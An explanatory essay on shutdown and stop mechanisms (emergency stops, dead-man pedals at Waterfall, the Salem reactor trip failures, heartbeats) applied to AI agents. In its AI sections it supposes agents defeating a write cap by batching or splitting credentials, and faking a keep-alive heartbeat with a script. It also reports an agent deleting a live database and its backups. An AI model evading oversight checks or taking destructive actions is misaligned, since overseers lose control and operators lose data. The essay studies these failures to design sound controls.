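# Shutdown designs for machines faster than their overseers, from dead-man switches to AI chip licences

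## Why a person at the stop button can be too slow

A shutdown design is a way for people or equipment to halt a machine when something goes wrong. The most familiar is the emergency stop, a red button that someone nearby is supposed to press. Railways, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and computer networks all contain machines that can do their damage before anyone understands what is happening, so the button is not enough. Engineers in these fields have also built dead-man switches, which stop a machine when its operator stops acting; interlocks, which block an action until stated conditions hold; automatic trading halts; and credentials that expire. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests, without a person approving each step. They can send requests faster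 than anyone can read them.

Whether a stop works depends on two lengths of time. *Stopping time* runs from the start of a fault to the end of its effects. *Hazard time* runs from the start of the fault to unacceptable harm. The design is adequate only if

detection + decision + action + run-down < hazard time.

Detection lasts until a sign of the fault reaches the overseer, meaning the person, team or program responsible for stopping the machine. Decision lasts until the overseer decides to stop it. Action includes pressing the button or typing the command, and lasts until the command reaches the machine. Run-down lasts from then until everything has stopped, as when a flywheel keeps turning, a train rolls on under its brakes, or a queue of requests already sent empties. The total delay is the sum of these parts, so a better brake doesn't help if nobody notices the fault.

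Deciding to press the button can take up most of the time needed to stop a machine, even when the machine is slow and the button is close. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts a case from February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to pull him free, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, but the man died ten days later.

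### Guards, reactors and rockets

Machine builders turned the condition into a formula long ago. A light curtain is a row of light beams between a worker and, say, a metal press; when a hand breaks a beam, the press stops. The hand keeps moving while the press slows down, so the curtain has to stand some way off. The traditional rule for how far is

S = K × T + C,

where S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K the speed of the approaching hand, T the time the system takes to stop, and C an allowance for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain reacts. With K = 2,000 mm/s, T = 0.3 s and C set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple, S comes to 600 mm. Divide that distance by the speed of the hand and the result is 0.3 s, the time the hand needs to arrive. The formula is the stopping-time condition with hazard time expressed as a distance.

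The current edition of the international standard ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls S the "separation distance" and T the "overall system response time", which runs from the moment the sensor reacts to the moment the machine has reached the intended level of safety. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. DDS is the reaching distance, formerly called C, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. If a K of 2,000 mm/s gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must still be at least 500 mm. In the example, the recalculation gives 480 mm, so under the 2024 edition the curtain could stand at 500 mm.

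American law has a simpler version. For mechanical power presses, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, an online guide from the federal workplace safety agency, multiplies the press's stopping time by 63 inches per second (again 1,600 mm/s) to get the minimum safe distance. The guide warns that this legal minimum leaves out several delays. A fuller industry formula adds the response times of the sensor and the control system and a margin for brake wear. OSHA also suggests periodically remeasuring the stopping time, since the safe distance may increase as the brake ages.

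None of these formulas allows time for a person to decide to stop the machine. If a colleague had to watch the press and hit a button, and took one second to do it, T would rise to 1.3 s and S to 2,600 mm, which is too far away for anyone to feed the press. The formulas also assume an approach speed. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from its calculations, so a guard placed according to the standard may be too close to protect a person who trips and falls towards the machine.

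In process plants, where the hazard is a chemical reaction, the time available to respond is called *process safety time*. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the main standard for safety systems in the process industries defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, so better valves do not lengthen it.

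Much of that time may be useless to the safety system. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for the standard, explained why in a January 2025 podcast for his consultancy, Kenexis. If a coolant pump fails on a chemical reactor, coolant keeps flowing for a while. The temperature then climbs through its normal range before it reaches the trip point, the reading at which the equipment automatically stops the process (a *trip*). Even then the sensor lags, because heat has to pass through the metal sleeve around it. If the vessel would burst ten minutes after the pump failed, and the sensor reached the trip point after seven, the safety system would have only three minutes to act. Marszal's committee was therefore drafting a new term, "maximum equipment response time", for the time that remains.

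Marszal divides that remainder among the components, with none set aside for an operator. His usual specification allows one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve, since valves close at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds, which brings the total to 32, and the engineer must then check that the process allows that long.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that a nuclear plant's safety systems should start automatically for any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in under 30 minutes, and that the plant should need no human help for about that long. The time is counted from when the control room receives the indication. Where the safety case does rely on an operator, the plant's owner has to show that the operator will finish the task early enough for the safety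 system to start and bring the plant to a safe condition.

The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people make most mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms, and that the risk falls as they get time to work out what is wrong. ONR says that no systematic analysis of response times lies behind the figure. It accepts a shorter time where there is little to work out. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, can easily see the few possible faults, and always has the same remedy, which is to stop the crane. A short decision time is plausible for an overseer in a similar position, but a person who gets an unexpected alert about a complicated system is closer to the reactor operator.

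Rocket launches show how to keep a human decision in the chain while accounting for the delay it adds. An official on the ground can order the destruction of a rocket that strays. The US launch rules reproduced in the FAA's *Flight hazard area analysis* (2012) required operators to work out the delay between a breach of the flight limits and the moment the system could end the flight. This delay included the official's decision and reaction time, which varies from person to person, and the delays in tracking, data processing, display and command equipment. The operator then used the result to set the flight limits, which had to be tighter if the official was slower.

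### A worked example in software

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent with permission to change records in a company's database follows a mistaken instruction and overwrites good records with bad ones, ten per second. A monitoring program raises an alert after 60 seconds. The engineer on duty checks the logs, wonders whether this is a scheduled job, and decides after five minutes to stop it. Cutting off the agent's access takes another 60 seconds. For simplicity, the example assumes that no changes are left in the queue.

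| Stage | Time | Records overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 s | 600 |
| Decision | 300 s | 3,000 |
| Action | 60 s | 600 |
| Total | 420 s | 4,200 |

Seven minutes is quick compared with real incidents. OpenAI's August 2026 procedure allows 30 minutes for an alert and 30 more for staff to rule out a false alarm before they must pause a run (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to halt its faulty orders.

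A counter in front of the database could refuse every write after the 200th until somebody approves more. At ten writes per second, the agent reaches this cap after 20 seconds, before the monitoring program has raised its alert. If the company can repair 500 records without serious trouble, its hazard time is 50 seconds, so the cap stops the agent in time but the engineer does not. Even an engineer who decided instantly would be too slow, because the agent would make 1,200 bad writes in the time needed to detect the problem and act on it.

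The gap widens as the agent speeds up. At 100 writes per second, the manual stop lets through 42,000 bad writes, while the cap still lets through only 200 and is reached in two seconds. A limit on the amount of harm stays effective as the machine gets faster, unlike a limit on response time. The cap still relies on human judgment, but the person who chose the number 200 did so in advance, with time to think.

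### What the machine does without a signal

The engineer's cut-off is a *command to stop*, meaning the agent runs until someone sends a signal. With *permission to continue*, the machine stops unless a signal keeps arriving. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described both when Hall interviewed him for *What even is an AI kill switch?* In a factory, he said, one big switch shuts off all the machines. For AI, he suggested building a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip, so that the system operates only if a message arrives each minute.

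If the cable to a stop button snaps, the button stops working and the machine keeps running, but a machine that depends on a keep-alive signal stops when the signal is cut. Similarly, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a power cut drops them into the core.

Requiring permission to continue does not make a hesitant overseer any faster, though. If the database agent runs on one-minute permissions under the same engineer, the alert still takes 60 seconds and the decision five minutes, and the last permission may then have up to 60 seconds left. The worst case is again 420 seconds and 4,200 records. The design helps when the engineer is asleep or the network is down, because the agent halts within a minute of the last signal instead of carrying on indefinitely, as it would under a command to stop.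 This works only if the signal depends on somebody being awake. If a script renews the permission every minute regardless, the agent will again run until someone stops it.

Either design needs a *safe state*, a condition the machine enters when stopped and can stay in with little harm. For a motor this is usually standstill, though Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* notes that an aircraft in flight is an exception. Perez points out that an abrupt halt in a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut down in a set order. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such provisions rarely specify what counts as one. For the database agent, a sensible choice would be to refuse new writes, undo any half-finished change and leave the records readable. Cutting the power halfway through an update might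 leave the accounts inconsistent, which could be worse than a few more bad records.

Stopping a machine when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a *spurious trip*, can also do harm. Pressing an escalator's stop button unnecessarily can injure riders. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that shutting down an AI system carries competitive and operational costs, and that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. The cap of 200 writes would also cause unnecessary stops. If the company runs 1,000 agent jobs a day and 2 percent of them legitimately need more than 200 writes, the cap interrupts 20 legitimate jobs daily, and staff will soon want to raise it. Raising it to 2,000 writes might nearly eliminate the interruptions, but the agent would then take 200 seconds to reach the cap, four times the hazard time.

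One compromise is to use two thresholds. ONR describes plants in which the operator makes the correction after a "High" alarm, when the plant is still within normal operation. If the plant leaves its normal range, it triggers a "High High" alarm and the safety system acts by itself.

### Three questions for every case

A designer should know what a machine will do if nobody acts. A press behind a light curtain stops anyway, but the escalator at Davis station kept running. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. That figure probably overstates how often stops are missing, because a stop that comes early enough leaves no harm to report, but it does suggest that inaction is common.

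The signal that controls a shutdown may come from a bystander, a sensor, a separate program or the machine itself. A regular signal from the machine shows little more than that it is running. Someone may also be able to cancel the signal. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to be able to start a safety system early, but not to switch it off while the plant still needs it.

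For most of the history of these designs, a machine could do nothing to evade the rule for stopping it. In Perez's comparison, a train resists its brakes only through momentum. The people around a machine could evade rules, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. An AI agent can do some of this itself. If it has information about the 200-write cap, it could pack a thousand records into each write or divide the job between two sets of credentials, and it might do so only because that is the shortest way to finish the task. Counting the records changed across the whole job, instead of the writes made with each set of credentials, would prevent both workarounds, provided the agent cannot access the counter.

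## The train driver's dead-man pedal and the Waterfall derailment of 2003

A driver who has fainted cannot press a stop button, so many trains have a dead-man switch, an old device that lets the train continue only while the driver keeps signalling. But the driver's body can keep giving that signal after he or she can no longer drive.

The Tangara, an electric train that Sydney's State Rail Authority introduced in 1988, had two dead-man controls. The driver had to either hold a foot pedal in a middle position, pressing neither too lightly nor too hard, or keep the power handle twisted. The train cut the power and applied the emergency brakes only if the driver did neither. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the authority's other precautions, including its medical checks on drivers, were based on the assumption that this system was infallible.

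### The accident

At 7:12:51 am on 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard at the back. About 20 seconds later the power handle moved to full and stayed there. The line ran downhill to a left-hand curve with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A train of this type would overturn on that curve at about 110 km/h, and this one entered it at about 117. All four carriages rolled over, then struck the supports of the overhead wires and a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

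The train carried two data loggers, but nobody had switched them on, so the investigators reconstructed the journey from signal records, acceleration tests and computer simulations. They found a high probability that the driver's heart had failed. One of his coronary arteries was severely blocked, and they found no sign that he had braked. They could not establish whether he applied full power before he collapsed or as he collapsed.

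The guard, who was the second safeguard, had an emergency brake valve in his compartment but didn't use it. To prevent the accident he would have had to notice the speed, work out what it meant, probably try to reach the driver by bell or intercom, wait for an answer and then open the valve, all in little more than a minute. Noticing the speed was hard because 77 of 209 trains had exceeded the limits on this stretch in the week up to the accident, and the guard had just spent a quarter of an hour on fast track. He told the official inquiry that he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late to prevent the accident.

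The authority had counted the guard as a safeguard against a driver's collapse but had not trained him for that role. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that guards did not learn to recognise a speeding train or decide what to do about one, and that some were reluctant to challenge a driver on any matter.

### Why the pedal stayed down

When the investigators tested the dead-man equipment from the wrecked train, it worked as built. On this train and five others, setting the pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg. Once set, the pedal released only when the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons. A driver therefore had to be conscious to set the pedal, but about half the setting force was enough to hold it down. The design drawing that the investigators found gave a minimum force for setting the pedal but none for releasing it.

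The driver weighed about 118 kg. The investigators recruited three police officers of his weight and height, sat them in a Tangara simulator and had them go limp. With both feet well forward, the weight of their legs alone kept the pedal set. One foot was enough if the legs were crossed. Knees or shoes jammed under the desk or the cab heater also kept the pedal set. A limp hand sometimes kept the power handle twisted too, but the testers could not repeat that reliably.

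The investigators concluded that anyone over 110 kg could hold the pedal down in this way. All three volunteers were heavy, so the tests did not establish the minimum weight needed. An earlier accident suggests that the problem was wider. In June 2001 an empty train in Melbourne passed a red signal at about 77 km/h and hit the back of a stationary passenger train at Footscray station. Its driver, who had probably fallen asleep, remembered nothing of the last minute or two. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369 and the empty express electric* (2001) found a strong possibility that his foot had kept the pedal in position without his knowing.

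The bureau cited a consultants' report from 1992, which estimated that a man's resting leg presses on a pedal with the weight of 7.2 kg (about 71 newtons) for the median man, 5.4 kg (53 newtons) for men near the light end of the range and 9.5 kg (93 newtons) for men near the heavy end. By the forces measured after Waterfall, the median leg is too light to push the pedal down but easily heavy enough to hold it there. The estimates depend on posture, so they do not prove that an average driver would have defeated the device, but they suggest that a body weight of 110 kg is a poor threshold.

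State Rail had known of the weakness for more than 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that it was possible in theory for a driver over 115 kg. Risk assessments and letters followed for another 12 years, but no one changed the pedal. Routine inspections did not expose the fault either. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until a lamp lit, which confirmed that the pedal could register a driver but did not test whether it would stop registering one who had collapsed.

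### The flag stick

Some drivers deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the wooden stick of a red signal flag, kept in each cab, between the desk and the pedal, where it pressed with about the right force. Investigators found marks that fitted such a stick in the rear cab of the wrecked train, and similar marks in all 29 other Tangara cars they examined at random. In eight of the 29, someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently to give the stick a better grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. They also heard of drivers using rubber bands and bags on the power handle. Nothing suggested that the driver at Waterfall had ever done any of this.

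This is a simple form of *anticipation*, in which behaviour changes because people, or the machine itself, know how and when a stop works. The drivers knew exactly what the pedal measured and used a stick to hold it in place.

A stiffer pedal would have solved the problem of the heavy leg but not that of the stick. It might even have encouraged drivers to use the stick, since they had already complained of strain injuries from the dead-man controls. Both the leg and the stick could hold the pedal in place because it needed only a steady force of the right size. To show that a person is paying attention, a signal has to include something that a weight cannot do, such as changing at the right moment.

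### Vigilance control and the German Sifa

*Vigilance control* requires the driver to respond periodically. A timer runs while the train moves. If the driver does nothing for a set period, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and if there is still no response the brakes apply. In a "task-linked" system, ordinary driving actions reset the timer, so a busy driver rarely sees the light. In January 2003 several Australian fleets had vigilance control, including State Rail's double-deck intercity trains, but the Tangaras did not.

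The intercity trains' system would probably have saved this train. A study for the official inquiry modelled it on the Tangara's journey and concluded that it would have braked in time. About 68 seconds passed between the application of full power and the last signal before the curve. The system only had to slow the train below its overturning speed, and at the braking rate that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau gives for Melbourne's suburban trains, losing 10 km/h takes a little over three seconds. The system could therefore have used nearly all the available time to establish that the driver was not responding.

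Vigilance control still left a thin margin. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only systems that were both task-linked and sensitive to speed could finish their cycle in under 60 seconds. The ministry warned that on another stretch of line a train might reach overturning speed in less time than the shortest cycle, so it would not call vigilance control a completely reliable substitute or back-up for the pedal. The Melbourne investigators thought vigilance control might prove more problematic than the pedal on a dense suburban network, where gaps between trains are short and the driver is already busy.

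German railways use a pedal device called the *Sifa*, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit. The driver keeps the pedal down but has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. In the version described by the medical researcher Peter and colleagues, a lamp lights after 30 seconds of unbroken pressure, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train stops automatically at 35. The train therefore stops even if a limp leg or a flag stick is holding the pedal down. Releasing the pedal for more than five seconds also triggers the brakes.

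How much the Sifa would have helped at Waterfall depends on when the driver collapsed, which nobody knows. If he lost consciousness just as he applied full power, the brakes would have come on at least 33 seconds before the signal. If he was still working the pedal half a minute later and then collapsed, they might have come on with only three seconds left.

A fixed time also means a longer distance at higher speed. Some versions of the Sifa correct for this. After the 30 seconds, according to Eisenbahnfreunde Berlin's *Safety drive circuit*, a wheel-driven gear takes over from the clock, sounds a buzzer after 75 metres and applies the brakes after another 75. American law scales the whole interval. The federal rule on "alerters", as locomotive vigilance devices are known there, sets the time before the alarm, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, at

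interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ speed in miles per hour,

give or take 10 seconds. At 60 mph this is 40 seconds and at 30 mph it is 80, and in both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile. (Below 20 mph the interval is about two minutes.) Moving the throttle or the brake handle, or sounding the horn or bell, can restart the count. The rule also requires crews to test the alerter before departure by letting the timer run out until the brakes apply. That test covers the case in which nobody responds.

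After Waterfall, the official inquiry recommended automatic train protection, which needs no signal from the driver. It compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and brakes if the train is going too fast, regardless of who or what is pressing the pedal. In March 2020, 17 years after the accident, the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) forecast that the Tangaras would have it by September 2022.

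### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

Computers use safeguards much like the pedal. A *heartbeat* is a regular signal whose absence triggers a stop. A *watchdog timer* is a counter, often in separate hardware, that restarts or halts a computer unless the program resets it before it runs out. It is meant to detect a frozen program.

Programmers can accidentally reproduce the Tangara's fault here. If they put the reset in a small routine that the processor runs every second whatever else is happening, the routine can keep resetting the counter after the main program has frozen, just as an unconscious driver's legs can hold down the pedal. It is safer to reset the counter only after every important part of the program has finished a piece of work, much as a task-linked system responds to actual driving.

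Even a well-made watchdog is of limited use against an AI agent, because an agent can do the wrong thing without freezing. For the heartbeat to serve as permission to continue, it has to come from the overseer. Suppose an overseer's console sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds to a gateway, a program that all the agent's actions must pass through. The gateway blocks the agent after 180 seconds without a heartbeat, and the agent takes five actions a second.

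After the console fails, the agent can take another 600 to 900 actions before the gateway blocks it. It can take 900 if the console fails just after sending a heartbeat, because it then has the full 180 seconds at 5 actions per second. If the next heartbeat was almost due, 60 of those seconds have already passed. An agent ten times as fast could take up to 9,000 actions under the same settings.

Heartbeats can go missing even when nothing is wrong, which complicates the obvious remedy of a shorter limit. Suppose the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred, at random, and a heartbeat arriving exactly at the limit still counts. The console sends 1,440 a day, so about 14 would go missing.

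| Gateway blocks the agent after | Further actions, at most | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s of silence | 300 | about 14 a day |
| 120 s of silence | 600 | about one a week |
| 180 s of silence | 900 | about one in two years |

The last figure is too optimistic for a real network, where losses come in clusters and a four-minute outage removes several heartbeats in a row. The first figure, 14 restarts a day, would be intolerable in most offices, and staff would soon look for an equivalent of the flag stick, such as a setting that turns the check off.

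The choice would be less stark if the gateway, like the Sifa with its lamp and horn, took a milder step before the full stop. It could slow the agent to one action every ten seconds as soon as a heartbeat is overdue, and still block it at 180 seconds. The agent would then get 300 actions in the first minute and 12 in the next two, a total of 312 instead of 900, and full stops would stay as rare as before. The agent would run slowly for about 14 minutes a day. Another improvement, suggested by the American formula, is to let each heartbeat authorise a number of actions instead of a length of time, like the cap on database writes. An allowance of 900 actions lasts three minutes at five a second and 18 seconds at fifty, so a faster agent needs more frequent heartbeats to keep working.

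More frequent heartbeats help in any case. With one every 20 seconds and a 60-second limit, the gateway still blocks the agent only after three in a row go missing. The agent can take at most 300 actions in that time, and a spurious trip happens about once in eight months. But nobody can sit at a console all day and confirm every 20 seconds that an agent should continue. A program will have to send the heartbeats, so they will show that the console is running and the network is up, but not whether anyone is watching.

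### Who or what sends the signal

An agent that can run code may be able to send the heartbeat itself. For example, the gateway might check whether a certain file has changed in the last three minutes, and the agent might be able to write to that file. If the agent has been told to finish a long job, and the job keeps halting whenever the file gets old, it might add a script that updates the file every minute. The halts look like a bug when the only goal is to finish the job, and the script is a reasonable fix.

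Engineers can prevent this workaround. The overseer's console can sign each heartbeat with a secret key that the agent cannot access, and the gateway can run on a separate machine. The agent might still record a valid heartbeat and resend it later, so each heartbeat should also include a response to a fresh random number from the gateway. An old recording then fails for the same reason that a flag stick fails against the Sifa, because the signal has to change in a way that the substitute cannot reproduce. These measures protect the channel, but they don't help if the agent writes the progress reports that a person relies on when deciding whether to renew.

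That person may also renew by habit. East Germany's state railway faced this problem after serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep while the pedal was still being worked. It responded with the Sifa 86, which lit a lamp at random times and distances and required the driver to press a button each time. Responding to an unpredictable signal without thinking is harder than keeping up a steady rhythm.

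An overseer who clicks "continue" once a minute does so 480 times in an eight-hour shift, nearly always with nothing wrong. The guard at Waterfall had grown used to fast trains in much the same way. Random timing would help show that the overseer is awake, but an awake overseer can still click without looking. A task-linked renewal would test the overseer's work itself. The overseer might have to judge whether a recent action shown on the console was within the agent's instructions, and some of these actions would be bad ones planted as tests. An overseer who approved a planted action would lose the power to renew until a colleague took over. The Melbourne investigators' objection applies here too, since each question distracts the overseer from the job it is supposed to check.

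No form of prompt also lets an overseer check every action. At five actions a second, the agent takes 300 in the minute between clicks, and an overseer who spent one second on each would need five minutes to review them. Even the most conscientious overseer must therefore rely on a sample or a summary, and the same is true when credentials are renewed by hand. It makes more sense to ask a person for a considered renewal every half hour, let a program send the frequent heartbeats that detect a broken link, and use something like automatic train protection to limit the damage between renewals. Without that protection, the agent could take 9,000 actions on the basis of one click.

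## Interlocks that switch off by default: the reactor trip failures at Salem in 1983

Automatic protection can break down too, so engineers often design it to stop the machine if that happens. In a *de-energise-to-trip* design, which is a form of permission to continue, the machine runs only while a signal current flows. Both reactors at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had this kind of trip system. In February 1983 the system on Unit 1 failed twice in four days, and each time an operator shut the reactor down by hand.

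### How a power cut stops a reactor

Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) explains that electromagnets held up Salem's rods. (A *scram* is a reactor trip, and a *transient* is a disturbance such as a pump failure.) The current for the magnets passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods.

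Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, a staff report of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the steps:

1. Typically, four separate instrument channels measure each important quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator.
2. Two logic circuits read all four channels. While the readings are normal, each circuit feeds current to a small electromagnet in its breaker, the *undervoltage coil*. When two of the four channels pass the limit, the circuit cuts that current.
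3. Until then the coil has held a lever against a spring. Without current, the spring moves the lever and releases the breaker's latch.
4. Stronger springs throw the breaker's contacts apart, the rod magnets lose their current, and the rods fall.

No step needs a person, and the whole sequence takes a few seconds. A broken wire to the coil has the same effect as a trip signal.

Requiring two of the four channels to agree reduces spurious trips. If each channel independently gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, at least one would be wrong about 3.9 percent of the time, but two or more would be wrong at once only 0.06 percent of the time. The requirement adds little risk of missing a real fault. If each channel also had an independent 1 percent chance of missing one, the trip would fail only if at least three missed it together, which would happen about four times in a million.

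Each breaker also had a second release, the *shunt coil*, which normally carries no current. Sending current through it is a command to stop and opens the latch, so the coil fails if its power supply does. At Salem, the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage coil, while the manual switch in the control room operated both coils.

### 22 and 25 February

On 22 February operators were starting up Unit 1 and had reached 20 percent power when an electrical supply failed during a switchover. Alarms went off, some equipment and indicators stopped working, and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. According to the *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant before the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off its switch, put it back and tripped the reactor. The automatic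 trip signal had come about three seconds earlier, according to the utility's *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983), but neither breaker had opened.

The two signals came so close together that nobody noticed the automatic one had failed. Lochbaum writes that the operators restarted the reactor two days later.

On 25 February, at 12 percent power, the steam generator level again fell far enough to set off the automatic trip signal, and both breakers stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor 25 seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis of the two events. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day as the failure, put the delay at about 30 seconds. A control room display had shown the trip signal, but the operators neither understood nor trusted it, so they checked the state of the plant. They took about half an hour to realise that the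 automatic trip had failed. The next day, prompted by questions from NRC inspectors, the utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, re-examined a computer printout and discovered the failure of 22 February as well.

The operators had some reason to distrust the alarm. Tests in March showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set it off without starting a trip.

### Why both breakers stuck

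The undervoltage attachments had jammed. Dircks attributes this mainly to excessive wear, which a lack of lubrication and poor maintenance had accelerated. Nobody appears to have lubricated the attachments between their manufacture in about 1972 and January 1983, when technicians used a lubricant other than the one the manufacturer recommended.

The default-off design itself made the undervoltage release weak. Its coil carries current for months at a time, and the resulting heat limits how strong the mechanism can be. A shunt coil carries current only for a moment, so it can pull harder. The manual trips on both days succeeded because the switch also energised the shunt coils, which need power to work. They opened the breakers after the fail-safe undervoltage releases had stuck.

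The same part had stuck before, during a test at the H. B. Robinson plant in December 1973. In 1974 the manufacturer, Westinghouse, advised its customers to clean and lightly lubricate the breakers, at first every six months. Salem's owner said it had not known of this advice. The NRC lists later failures at three other plants. At Salem's Unit 2, one breaker stuck during a test in August 1982, and on 6 January 1983 one stuck during a real trip from 46 percent power. The second breaker opened that time and shut the reactor down, as the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* describes. The work orders for the maintenance that followed classed it as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed it.

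Two breakers in series give much less protection when both get the same poor maintenance. In NRC's risk model, the first half of the trip system, essentially one breaker, has a 0.15 percent chance of failing when needed. If the second were independent, both would fail together once in about 440,000 demands. The model instead gives the second a 19 percent chance of failing once the first has failed, so that

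0.0015 × 0.19 = 0.000285,

or about once in 3,500 demands. The shared cause makes a double failure more than 100 times as likely.

The plant's tests did not reveal the problem either. Staff tested each undervoltage attachment every two months and opened the breakers every week using the shunt coil. The weekly exercise could show that a breaker opened, but it did not test the undervoltage attachment, on which the automatic trip depended. It may also have contributed to the failures, since the investigators listed nicks and wear from frequent operation among the likely causes.

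### How much time the operators had

The worst case the NRC considered was a total loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, with no trip. The pressure would stay within design limits if the operators shut down the turbine within about 90 seconds. At Salem they had needed up to 30 seconds to assess the plant, and NRC staff who walked through the revised procedure found that all the control room steps took less than another 30. A total of less than a minute makes a human backup plausible, but the 90 seconds start with the loss of feedwater, so the time the water level takes to fall to the trip point reduces the margin.

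Operators may fail to trip a reactor by hand even when they have enough time. NRC's analysis gives a 10 percent chance of that failure, and estimates the combined risk of core damage from the two events at 0.46 percent, or about 1 in 220. The estimate may be too high for the second event, because the model did not adjust for the reactor's low power. On the other hand, Dircks reports that when the utility retrained its operators in March, only one of five test papers that NRC staff sampled listed all seven steps for a failed trip without error.

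A human backup also needs its own route to the machine, as the manual switch at Salem had through a separate coil. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in June 1980, Lochbaum recounts, operators pressed the manual trip buttons and 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go fully in. Water pressure drives the rods at that kind of plant, and something had probably blocked the drainage that half of them shared. The buttons acted through the same drains, so the operators could do little but press them again. They did so twice over the next eight minutes, and 47 rods were still partly out. An automatic trip six minutes later inserted them all.

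### What the regulator changed

In July 1983 the NRC told plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) also called for testing after maintenance and for a review of every unscheduled shutdown before restart, including whether the safety equipment had responded properly. Such a review after 22 February could have revealed that the reactor had stopped only because someone tripped it manually. A new procedure also required Salem's operators to trip the reactor as soon as the indicators showed an automatic trip demand, without first assessing the plant. The NRC accepted that this would cause a few unnecessary trips.

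A federal rule followed in June 1984. Its current text, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires every pressurised water reactor to have separate equipment that starts the backup feedwater and shuts down the turbine if a trip fails. This equipment must be independent of the trip system from the sensor's output to the final device. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox also need a second, different way to cut power to the rods. The rule does not require this of Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's.

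Lochbaum considers the rule "too little, too late". A consultant had warned in 1969 that a common cause could disable a trip system. Lochbaum also thinks the repairs that the NRC ordered after Browns Ferry and Salem improved reliability more than the rule did. J. Ebersole suggested at a meeting in June 1983 that the staff look for common causes of failure in all reactor safety systems instead of concentrating on the trip system (NRC, *Electrical Systems Minutes*, 1983). The failures at Salem support this suggestion, because neglected maintenance can affect any equipment with moving parts.

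### When someone attacks the safety system

The breakers at Salem failed by accident, but intruders can also attack safety equipment deliberately. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. The controllers failed safe and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion.

The default-off design helped because the interference showed up as a fault. But tampering might leave a controller appearing to work normally, so a plant also has to block access to the controllers by people and programs that have no reason to change them.

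### Default-deny permissions for AI agents

For an AI agent, the equivalent of de-energise-to-trip is *default deny*, in which every tool and action is blocked unless someone has granted it. A gateway can hold the list of grants and enforce it. If the gateway crashes or cannot read the list, no action gets through.

This check, like the heartbeat check, has to run outside the agent's own process. The agent must also have no way to bypass the gateway, such as a password that gives it direct access to the database. At Salem, all the current for the rods passed through the breakers, and a spare cable bypassing the breakers would have made the trip useless.

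PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, lost its data in April 2026 because no such block was in place. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

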